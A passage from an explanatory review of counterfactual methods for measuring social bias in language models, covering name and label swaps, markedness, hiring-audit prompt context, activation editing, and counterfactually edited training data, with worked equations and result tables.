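The same method can test attitudes toward organizations and public figures. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, such as judging financial risk or diplomatic credibility. Each sentence was supposed to contain enough information to determine the answer. One describes a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification", so the right answer is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

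The researchers gave each possible answer a weight w, with higher weights for more favorable answers, and used the model's probabilities to calculate an expected score for entity e in sentence s:

$$s(e) = \sum_k w_k\, P(k \mid s, e), \qquad \delta(e) = \frac{s(e) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entities' scores in that sentence. A positive δ means the name received a more favorable answer than average. They then averaged δ over sentences and tasks.

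Models favored left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. They also favored Western and wealthier countries over countries in the Global South, favored Western companies, and penalized defense and pharmaceutical firms. The preference for the West remained when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian.

The audit contains 1.9 billion data points because it combines every name and sentence with 16 models, three languages and four kinds of prompt. It uses only about 12,000 different sentences. To check whether results from invented sentences carry over to real text, the researchers repeated the swaps in news articles, tweets and other existing data. For two versions of Llama 3 70B in English, scores from real and invented text correlated at 0.80 to 0.95.

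The method is better at ranking names than at showing how much they matter. Suppose the expected scores of three countries are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 in one sentence, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in another. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the countries exactly the same values of δ in both cases, although only the differences in the second sentence are likely to affect a decision. Because δ compares each name with the average, a model that treats some names better must also appear to treat others worse.

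Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced bias, whereas post-training increased the demographic effects in hiring. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model that has learned to follow instructions should rely more on a sentence that determines the answer. When two candidates are about equally good, the text doesn't determine the choice, so a learned preference can affect it more.

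### Models that judge other models' answers

Counterfactual pairs can also reveal what automated judges reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness of answers, and compared the models' preferences with those of people. For each feature they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Their miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the human majority:

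$$\mathrm{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| m_i - h_i \right|$$

where m is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature, h is 1 if most of the people do, and both are otherwise 0.

People usually preferred lists, as the reward models did, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of pairs. The models' strong preference for lists therefore looks like the worst bias only if human judgments are ignored. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is more than the roughly 50 percent that tossing a coin would have produced.

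People chose the flattering answer about 50 percent of the time, and reward models chose it about as often. General-purpose models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data to find out where the models might have picked up these preferences. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. But these were ordinary answers that differed in many ways. People may have preferred an answer with technical terms because it was more accurate, and a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to reward the terms themselves.

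## What else changes when a name or group label is swapped

Hiring audits have signaled race with names and with explicit labels, and their results disagree. Either signal can convey something besides race. A first name may suggest how well off someone's parents were, and writers seldom put "White" before a job title.

### Labels that writers usually leave out

Markedness is the habit of mentioning a person's group only when it differs from the assumed default. American writers tend to call a woman a "female CEO" and a man just a "CEO". They also mention race more often for people who are not White. "White president" sounds odd, while "Black president" is familiar, because writers rarely mention a White president's race.

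Changing "Black" to "White" in a template changes the stated race but also replaces a familiar phrase with an unusual one. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue that this distorts tests of bias. They put labels for six groups (American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White) into three sets of templates and had models classify each sentence as negative, neutral or positive.

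| Template set | Example | Right answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage" | A third each negative, neutral and positive |
| NS-Prompts | "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" | All neutral |
| Regard | "[Person of a stated race] was a pimp" | A mix of all three |

The researchers trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentiment, five times each. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. To check whether this training caused the results, they also asked six models without this training, including Gemma and Qwen 2.5, for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences.

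Their measure starts from the false-positive rate. For the answer "negative", this is the share of neutral and positive sentences that a model wrongly calls negative. The gap for group g is its rate minus the average rate of the six groups:

$$d_g = \mathrm{FPR}_g - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}\mathrm{FPR}_h$$

Suppose a model wrongly calls 16 percent of the sentences about White people negative, and 10 percent of those about each other group. The average across groups is 11 percent, so the gap is +5 points for White people and −1 point for each other group. Kohankhaki and colleagues calculated the same gap for sentences that a model wrongly called positive. A model seems to disfavor a group if it wrongly calls sentences about that group negative more often than average and positive less often than average.

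On the Amazon templates, most of the trained models gave text labeled White significantly more wrong negatives than average, and all of them gave it fewer wrong positives. The differences on Regard were similar but smaller. On the job descriptions in NS-Prompts, every model gave it fewer wrong positives, but only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models gave it noticeably more wrong negatives. Asking models directly produced a noisier version of the same pattern.

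The effect was much weaker in some newer models. For false negatives, the difference between the highest and lowest groups averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. For false positives, it was still 8.9 points for Llama 3 8B. White was the highest or lowest group 58 percent of the time for false negatives and every time for false positives. If the six groups were ordered randomly, White would be highest or lowest about 33 percent of the time.

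The confidence intervals reflect differences between five runs of each model, not the choice of templates or labels. Judging by the number of sentences per group, the researchers used only one term for White people but three for American Indians. Another term for White people, such as "Caucasian", might have given a different result.

### Artifact or real dependence

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people. Most English training text comes from places where White people are the majority and writers don't mention that someone is White, so a sentence that does is unlike the text the models learned from. The researchers found a similar pattern for two other groups that writers rarely label, heterosexual people and, less consistently, men. The pattern for race appeared in models whose accuracy on the Amazon sentences ranged from 43 to 92 percent, so poor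 classification is probably not the cause.

Consistency across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real bias learned from similar training text would also be consistent. The models do depend on the label, whatever the reason, but it is uncertain what the result means for ordinary text. A model that misjudges "a White cartoonist" might have no trouble with an article about a White cartoonist, because the article would probably never use the word "White".

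Markedness also doesn't explain why the errors were negative. If unusual phrases only made the models less accurate, wrong positives should have become more common too, but they became less common. The errors may have been negative because writers who do mention that someone is White are often discussing racism or racial conflict, so models learn to associate the label with negative text.

Some templates also change meaning when the label is swapped. "A splendid show of White heritage" sounds like something a white nationalist would say, so a model may be right not to classify it as positive. Garg and colleagues' example of "black power" and "white power" has the same problem. The job descriptions don't, and on those, most models wrongly classified text with the White label as negative no more often than average.

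Many models treated text labeled African American much like text labeled White, which a tester would normally take as evidence of bias against Black people. But if the templates can produce a misleading gap for one group, they may do so for another. The gaps are also relative to the average, so in the example above, five groups appear slightly favored only because the model made more errors about the sixth.

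The most direct test would be to train a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often, then repeat the experiment. If the gap disappeared, markedness would be the likely cause. Kohankhaki and colleagues left this for future work because of the cost. They suggest a cheaper test, comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" to isolate the effect of the label. This requires knowing which group the unlabeled phrase represents in the model, and it may represent a mixture of groups.

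A tester could also add a rare but harmless label, such as "left-handed CEO". If that label produced as many wrong negatives as "White CEO", rarity would be enough to explain the errors.

The best evidence of a bias that matters in practice would come from texts by or about people whose race is known from records or their own statements. If models also judged those texts more harshly when the people were White, the templates' wording could not be the reason. Kohankhaki and colleagues cite two studies that identified groups without inserting labels and did not find this pattern. However, one was about chest X-rays, so it is weak evidence of how models read text.

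Markedness might explain part of the disagreement between the hiring audits, since a penalty for the word "White" would look like the advantage for Black candidates that Wang, Shen and Thaler found. But they listed race in a block of personal details, as on a form, where "White" is an ordinary entry. Testing the same résumés without the race line would show whether the label "White" lowers a candidate's chances or "Black" raises them.

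### Faulty pairs in published benchmarks

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) had already listed markedness among the problems in its review of four widely used sets of sentence pairs: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, the paper also found poor definitions, misaligned pairs and failures of logic, but did not measure how much these faults changed the results.

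Two invented pairs show why such faults matter in a test that checks which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. In the first, "Christians celebrate Easter" becomes "Muslims celebrate Easter". A higher probability for the original reflects a fact about religion and is not evidence of a stereotype. In the second, "The poor man stole the car" becomes "The Canadian man stole the car". This compares an income group with a nationality, so a higher probability for either sentence has no clear meaning.

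Averaging over more pairs doesn't correct these faults. If a fifth of the pairs in a benchmark resemble the one about Easter, a model with no stereotypes will still seem to have some, and a better-informed model may get a worse score.

### What a name suggests besides race

Names avoid the problem of markedness because readers expect to see one on a résumé. But a name can reveal some of the reasons parents chose it. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews what names convey in different societies. In Germany, people associate "Kevin" with a lower social class. South Indian names often indicate caste. "Andrea" and "Nicola" are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

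Names also go in and out of fashion, so they are a clue to a person's age, and some change their usual gender within a few decades. Immigrant parents may have to choose between a name that expresses their identity and one that protects the child from stigma, so sociologists have studied such names as a sign of how families feel about assimilation. Many Chinese people use a Western name at work. A test that compares an applicant with a Chinese name to one called Emily may therefore be comparing a recent immigrant with someone born in the country. It also leaves out Chinese applicants called Emily.

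In an audit that swaps names, an effect of class could look like an effect of race. Suppose a model ignores race but gives applicants 82 points if their names sound upper-class and 80 if they don't. If 8 of the 10 White names in the audit sound upper-class and only 2 of the 10 Black names do, the White applicants average 81.6 points and the Black applicants 80.4. The audit would show a racial gap of 1.2 points. Adding more names chosen in the same way would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the gap.

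Bertrand and Mullainathan's check for class effects applies only to the names they used and to employers in two American cities. A language model may have learned different associations from its training text, so an audit of a model needs its own check.

A tester who picks at random from a list of distinct names will get mostly rare ones, and a model may react to the rarity. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of first names in Israel, in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91 percent of the population but made up about 3 percent of distinct names.

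Many people's names don't signal their race. Gautam and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lockhart and colleagues that compared programs' guesses of race or gender from names with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. The programs misclassified 55 to 75 percent of people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, but less than 10 percent of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. Black and White parents in the United States choose many of the same names, so an audit that uses only names like Lakisha and Jamal leaves out a large share of Black applicants, who may be treated better or worse than applicants with those names.

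Gautam and colleagues accept research on what models associate with names but reject conclusions about real people's identities drawn from names alone. They consider tests with imaginary people "marginally acceptable" because these still reinforce the idea that a name reveals who someone is. Most résumé audits of language models are tests of this kind. These audits are easier to interpret if they report results for distinctively Black names instead of for Black applicants in general.

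### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The obvious remedy for the class problem, choosing Black and White names that suggest the same class, assumes that race can change while class stays fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this kind of assumption is wrong in principle, not just hard to satisfy in an experiment.

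She criticizes the idea that discrimination is the effect of race on a decision when everything else about the person is identical. This idea makes sense only if race can be separated from everything else. But most scholars and judges say they accept the constructivist view that history and social practice, including slavery, segregation and immigration law, created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Race in this sense affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their achievements.

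Kohler-Hausmann applies this point to the design of audits. A researcher who wants two applicants to be equally educated might give both a high school diploma. Because segregation left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, an employer may value the same diploma less when the applicant is Black. Naming a mostly White school on the Black applicant's résumé could prompt other assumptions. The researcher could try to cancel every such association, but that would leave only a physical trait or a name with no more social meaning than freckles, and a society would have no special reason to outlaw a dislike of it.

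Changing the applicant's race therefore also changes what the rest of the résumé means, unless race is stripped of its social meaning, in which case the experiment is no longer about race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They object to causal diagrams that show sex as a separate factor affecting others, such as a person's choice of job. On a constructivist view, social relations and meanings make up the category of sex, so a diagram cannot treat all of them as effects of sex.

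Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by elimination in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They consider three views of race. Skeptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists treat race as a product of social history and power, which arguably cannot be varied on its own. Only the view that race is a biological attribute fits the counterfactual test easily, and that view is scientifically outdated. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a socially constructed race cannot be varied on its own, which defenders of the tests dispute.

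Kohler-Hausmann still regards audits as valuable evidence. In her view, people rightly recognize discrimination in the results because they already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response. That belief is a moral judgment informed by knowledge of society, and the experiment cannot supply it. She therefore disputes that experiments are the "gold standard" for detecting discrimination, although *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports that many people see audit studies that way.

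### Changing the signal instead of the category

The usual reply is that an audit changes only what the employer believes about an applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Kohler-Hausmann answers that this reply moves the problem to the employer's perception, because an employer doesn't perceive race as a separate feature added to otherwise identical people. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that there is no universally agreed perception of race to manipulate.

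Weinberger (2023) gives a stronger reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the decision. The experimenter changes S from the value it has to the value it would have if C were different, leaves C itself unchanged, and observes Y. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this when they replaced a distinctively Black name with a distinctively White one.

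Weinberger compares this with the price of paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. That would show that authenticity affects the price, even though its value is a social convention and the label differs from authenticity itself. Similarly, race can be socially constructed and still differ from the names and other signs people use to recognize it.

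This answers the claim that counterfactual tests require a biological view of race, but the problem of the diploma remains. If an employer or a model values the same diploma less under a Black name, the test counts that as part of the name's effect. The test can detect the difference in treatment, but not whether it was caused by an assumption about schools or a dislike of Black applicants.

The method works best when a tester can change all the relevant signals. Weinberger points out that a name swap would fail if the employer could still infer race from the applicant's neighborhood or college. Language models suit the method because a tester can control every word they receive. An invented résumé with few personal details is close to ideal, but a real one may contain dozens of clues to the applicant's race.

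Some behavior has no clear boundary between what signals a person's group and everything else. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't rule out bias against Clinton as a woman, because people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman. A fairer comparison might need the man to smile less and change his manner in other ways. Weinberger concludes that once the list of necessary changes becomes open-ended, the effect of gender no longer has a clear causal meaning. A tester who wants to change the writer's gender in a long chat transcript or personal essay could face the same difficulty.

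Sometimes the choice of edit depends on a legal or moral question. Weinberger discusses a case in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex. But he would still have lost it if he had been a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. A tester who changes "he" to "she" in a text that mentions a husband must likewise decide whether to change "husband" to "wife".

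Weinberger also concedes that the method cannot determine where race ends and class begins, because choosing a signal presupposes an answer. The measured gap includes any disadvantage that a model attaches to Black names because they suggest poverty, unless the names are matched for class. An audit can report the gap with and without matching to show how much of it depends on that choice.

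## Why a bare test can miss bias that appears in use

A hiring audit can use well-matched names and still mislead if its prompt differs from what an employer would use. Many audits give a model only a résumé and a short instruction. A real prompt might also name the company, describe its culture and state how many applicants the company can interview. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such details can produce large racial and gender gaps in models that seemed fair without them.

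### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used more than 100 real résumés for jobs in information technology. They gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Tamkin and colleagues, ruled out discrimination in either direction. A third was an instruction to check the assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest was three paragraphs on equal opportunity.

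The models treated Black and White candidates almost equally when given only these instructions. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job locations and text from its careers page about the company's culture. The table gives averages over the four warnings. A positive gap means the model chose Black candidates more often.

| Model | Racial gap, short prompt | Racial gap, with Meta's text | Share interviewed, short prompt | Share interviewed, with Meta's text |
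|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Mistral's gap reached 15 points with one of the warnings. The models also tended to favor women, usually by a smaller margin. GPT-4o had already chosen women 3.8 points more often with the short prompt and 6.1 points more often with Meta's text.

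Text from General Motors and Palantir produced biases in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page, such as "people from all backgrounds", was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. They did not identify which other part of the text caused the biases.

Some of the increase comes from stricter decisions. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a slight preference can change few decisions. In the short prompt, Mistral's preference for Black candidates was about 0.17 in log-odds. The same preference would produce a gap of about 4 percentage points at the lower interview rate, roughly a third of the observed gap. Strictness cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 12B, which slightly favored White candidates before the change.

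Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points in three commercial models, even with Meta's text. But the gap returned, at about 5 to 8 points, when Karvonen and Marks added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent. With this rule and one of the warnings, GPT-4o chose to interview 12.6 percent of Black candidates and 6.3 percent of White ones, which is twice the rate, though the gap was only about six points. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning in conditions with a significant gap and found no mention of race or gender.

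### The wording of the job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. Six small open models scored how well a job suited each candidate, from 1 to 10. The candidates had the same qualifications but different stated races. Half the advertisements used inclusive language, such as a welcome to people from underrepresented backgrounds. The others had the same job titles but used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way to exclude people.

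| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | Exclusionary advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 |

Scores fell further for candidates who are not White, and the researchers conclude that exclusionary language penalizes them. But White candidates had the lowest average score in both conditions, so the exclusionary wording removed most of the other groups' advantage without putting those groups behind. The inclusive advertisements are also hard to interpret as a test of bias, because welcoming underrepresented candidates may give a model a reason to favor them.

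The direction of the gender gap depended on the advertisement. Men averaged 6.85 and women 6.72 when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and titles such as Regional Director. With words such as "supportive" and titles such as Patient Care Coordinator, men averaged 7.11 and women 7.53. The change in scores was statistically significant only for women. Auditors who used different kinds of advertisement could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

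Many benchmark sentences provide even less context than a bare résumé test. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues give the example of a claim that men are better than women at physical labor. The claim expresses a bias when the subject is hiring, but could be neutral in a discussion of biology. They added context to 2,291 benchmark sentences and measured how much a model's behavior varied. The resulting scores correlated at 0.65 with human judgments of whether a sentence had enough context. Those judgments are subjective, though. When three people first checked where context could be added, they agreed no more often than by chance.

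### Inferring race from a college

A model may still infer race after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

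With Meta's text in the prompt, all four open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2 to 8 points. The comparison is imperfect because a college also suggests prestige and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, although a preference for women would work against its graduates.

Models infer some groups more reliably than others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns, affiliations and other clues to résumés, then asked four models which group each candidate belonged to. The models identified the intended group in at least 98.5 percent of answers about Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but in 48 percent for Native American candidates and only 8 percent for White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test meant to compare Black and White candidates may therefore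 compare Black candidates with people whose race the model treats as unstated. However, a model that doesn't name a candidate's race may still have picked up some information about it.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing how the model processes a prompt. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. How far an activation lies along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present.

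To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for each racial group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a length of one. Call this direction u. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Whenever the model processes a prompt, the edit replaces each activation v with

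$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Suppose the average position is 1 for one group and 3 for the other, so that b is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.3. The parts of the activation unrelated to this direction stay the same. The researchers made the same correction for gender, and applied both at every token and layer.

The edit reduced the average gap across all four warnings to under 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to under 1 point. With a single warning, the remaining gap was sometimes as large as 5 points.

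After the edit, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability across many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B chose 48 percent of White candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 percent of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that alone would not explain why the new rate was higher than either group's earlier rate. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 percent, close to the rate for White candidates.

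The edit requires no retraining, but it needs access to the model's activations, which a company using GPT-4o through OpenAI's service does not have.

The edit also helps explain the college results. Karvonen and Marks derived the race direction from scenarios that signaled race by means other than colleges, yet neutralizing it in the college résumé test reduced the average gaps to about 2 points or less. If the models had favored Howard for its technology courses, the edit should have made little difference. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and that the inference affected their decisions.

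The evidence is not conclusive, because the direction may also capture class or other things the model associates with race. The edit might also have disturbed the decision more generally, as the higher acceptance rate for Gemma 3 12B suggests. A useful control would be to edit an unrelated direction by the same amount and check whether the preference for historically Black colleges remains.

### Multiple-choice questions and free text

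A model that avoids stereotypes when it chooses from a list may still use them when it writes freely. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, compared how ten models behaved on the two tasks. They started from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenarios involving people from different groups. The ambiguous scenarios don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct choice is "unknown".

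One scenario involves a man and a woman who leave graduate school. Jin and colleagues added that "one" planned to marry and adopt children while "the other" had a job opportunity, without specifying which was which. They asked a model to continue the story, then had GPT-4 read the result and determine who had left for the job. To avoid mistaking a habit of describing the first person first for a stereotype, they repeated the task with the man and woman in the opposite order. Their bias score is

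$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{n_b - n_c}{N}$$

where N is the number of story pairs. A pair adds 1 to n_b if both stories follow the stereotype, or one half if one story follows it and the other leaves the roles undetermined. The count n_c works the same way for stories that reverse the stereotype.

All ten models followed stereotypes more often than they reversed them, with scores of 0.10 to 0.18 in English and 0.12 to 0.25 in Korean. Models with more bias on the multiple-choice questions did not show more bias in their stories. The coefficient relating the two scores was 0.015 in English, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.102 in Korean, barely significant (p = 0.048).

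Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to show less bias on multiple-choice questions but more in the stories they wrote. In Korean stories, for example, GPT-4o had a bias score of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One possible reason is that a model can answer "unknown" to a multiple-choice question but usually has to decide who the characters are when it writes a story.

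Free text can also make a model look less biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 360 BBQ questions about gender to three small models in several formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. The models gave more noncommittal answers in free text, and the scoring treated these as "unknown".

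A cautious answer can also be wrong. In one scenario, a girl finds her math class too easy while a boy is afraid of failing. When asked to choose from a list who is bad at math, Mistral chose the boy, but in free text it replied that the information did not directly show this. Merzlyakova and colleagues also asked models to rate their agreement with statements about each person. Strong ratings for and against the stereotype often canceled out, producing an average near zero.

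### Unequal outcomes with no name to swap

Some systems never receive a name, a pronoun or a college. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied one such system using records of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games from the vendor, pymetrics, that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of other people in its database. The classifier then recommended or rejected applicants based on their gameplay.

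Changing an applicant's name could not affect these recommendations, so a name swap would find no bias. The outcomes were still unequal. Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which compares a group's selection rate s with that of the most selected group:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Across all jobs, the system recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. But when the researchers examined each job separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of jobs, which received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent of jobs, which received 15 percent of Asian applicants' applications.

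Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of an imaginary system that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance. Suppose it recommends 80 percent of Black applicants for the warehouse and 40 percent for finance, and 60 percent of White applicants for each. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each job, the overall rate is 60 percent for both groups. But in finance, the rate for Black applicants is only 0.67 times the rate for White applicants.

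The insurer that charged more for red cars had the same kind of problem, because an apparently neutral feature led to unequal results. In the hiring system, the feature was a pattern of gameplay. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each classifier, and the games did not openly refer to race.

Outcome data also have limits. Only about 40 percent of the applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they could not tell how much of the difference in selection reflected relevant abilities. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal.

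Swapping names can show that a name changes a decision, while outcome data reflect everything the system uses. Either method can therefore miss bias that the other finds. For example, a system might penalize Black names but favor another feature more common among Black applicants, leaving the selection rates equal. A language model used for hiring should be tested with both methods.

### What a test has to copy

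The role and the requested output affect whether bias appears, as does the rest of the prompt. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation for each of 2,484 résumés, which contained different clues to the applicant's identity. Salary estimates averaged 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions than for the female versions. But the researchers had also described the men and women differently, for example as a "technical lead" or a "people manager".

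The researchers separated the two influences on 300 of the résumés by swapping the descriptions. When told to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of four models gave higher salary estimates for the same description if the name, title and pronouns were male. Only one did so when told to act as a senior HR expert. The same change rarely had a significant effect on the kinds of adjectives in the written recommendations, so a test of the adjectives alone could have missed the difference in salary estimates.

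An employer should test with the full prompt it uses, including the advertisement, company text, assigned role and any instructions against bias. The test should also measure the output the employer relies on. If the employer ranks applicants and interviews the top tenth, the test should measure who enters the top tenth, because a small difference in average scores could have a large effect there. If a recruiter reads a written summary, the test should include the summary and, ideally, the recruiter's decision.

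The résumés should resemble those of real applicants and include indirect clues, such as colleges and memberships. A tester can remove or change those clues along with the name to check whether they affect the result. Karvonen and Marks note that even their realistic prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions.

A test result also applies only to the model tested. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a 2023 OpenAI model favored White candidates by 2.1 points, a 2024 model favored Black candidates by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap. An employer that updates its model needs to run the test again, even if nothing else in its hiring process has changed.

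## What models fail to learn from edited examples

The best-studied way to train a model on counterfactual pairs is to add examples to its training data that have been edited to change the correct label. The hope is that the model will learn what determines the label by seeing two nearly identical texts with different labels. The first results were promising, but later ones were mixed.

### Editing reviews to reverse the verdict

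Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them favorable, and had two crowd workers edit each one to reverse its verdict. Workers replaced single words, changed star ratings, added qualifiers (a "fantastic" underwater world became one that was "supposed to be fantastic") or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. The researchers read all the edited reviews, rejected about 2 percent and kept one edited version of each original. Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker 65 cents.

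The researchers then trained several models on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that weighs individual words, and of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original reviews | Simple classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
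| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

After training only on original reviews, the simple classifier did no better than chance on edited ones. Training only on edited reviews didn't solve this, because they contain many of the same spurious correlations in reverse. An unfavorable review of a horror film becomes favorable after editing but still contains the word "horror". When the training data includes both versions, "horror" appears equally often with each verdict and no longer helps predict the verdict. Models trained on both versions were less than 2 points worse on original reviews than models trained on the same number of originals.

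High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence by itself, since the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. Results on other kinds of text are more convincing. Training BERT on the combined data instead of an equal number of original reviews raised its accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Kaushik and his co-authors tried five models on these three kinds of text, and the combined data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

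They also edited examples for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the hypothesis alone often gives away the answer. A model trained on 8,300 hypotheses without their premises was right 60 percent of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. After training on the same amount of data with edits included, it was right only 44 percent of the time. That drop is an improvement, because nobody can do the task properly without the premise.

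### An explanation and some disappointing results

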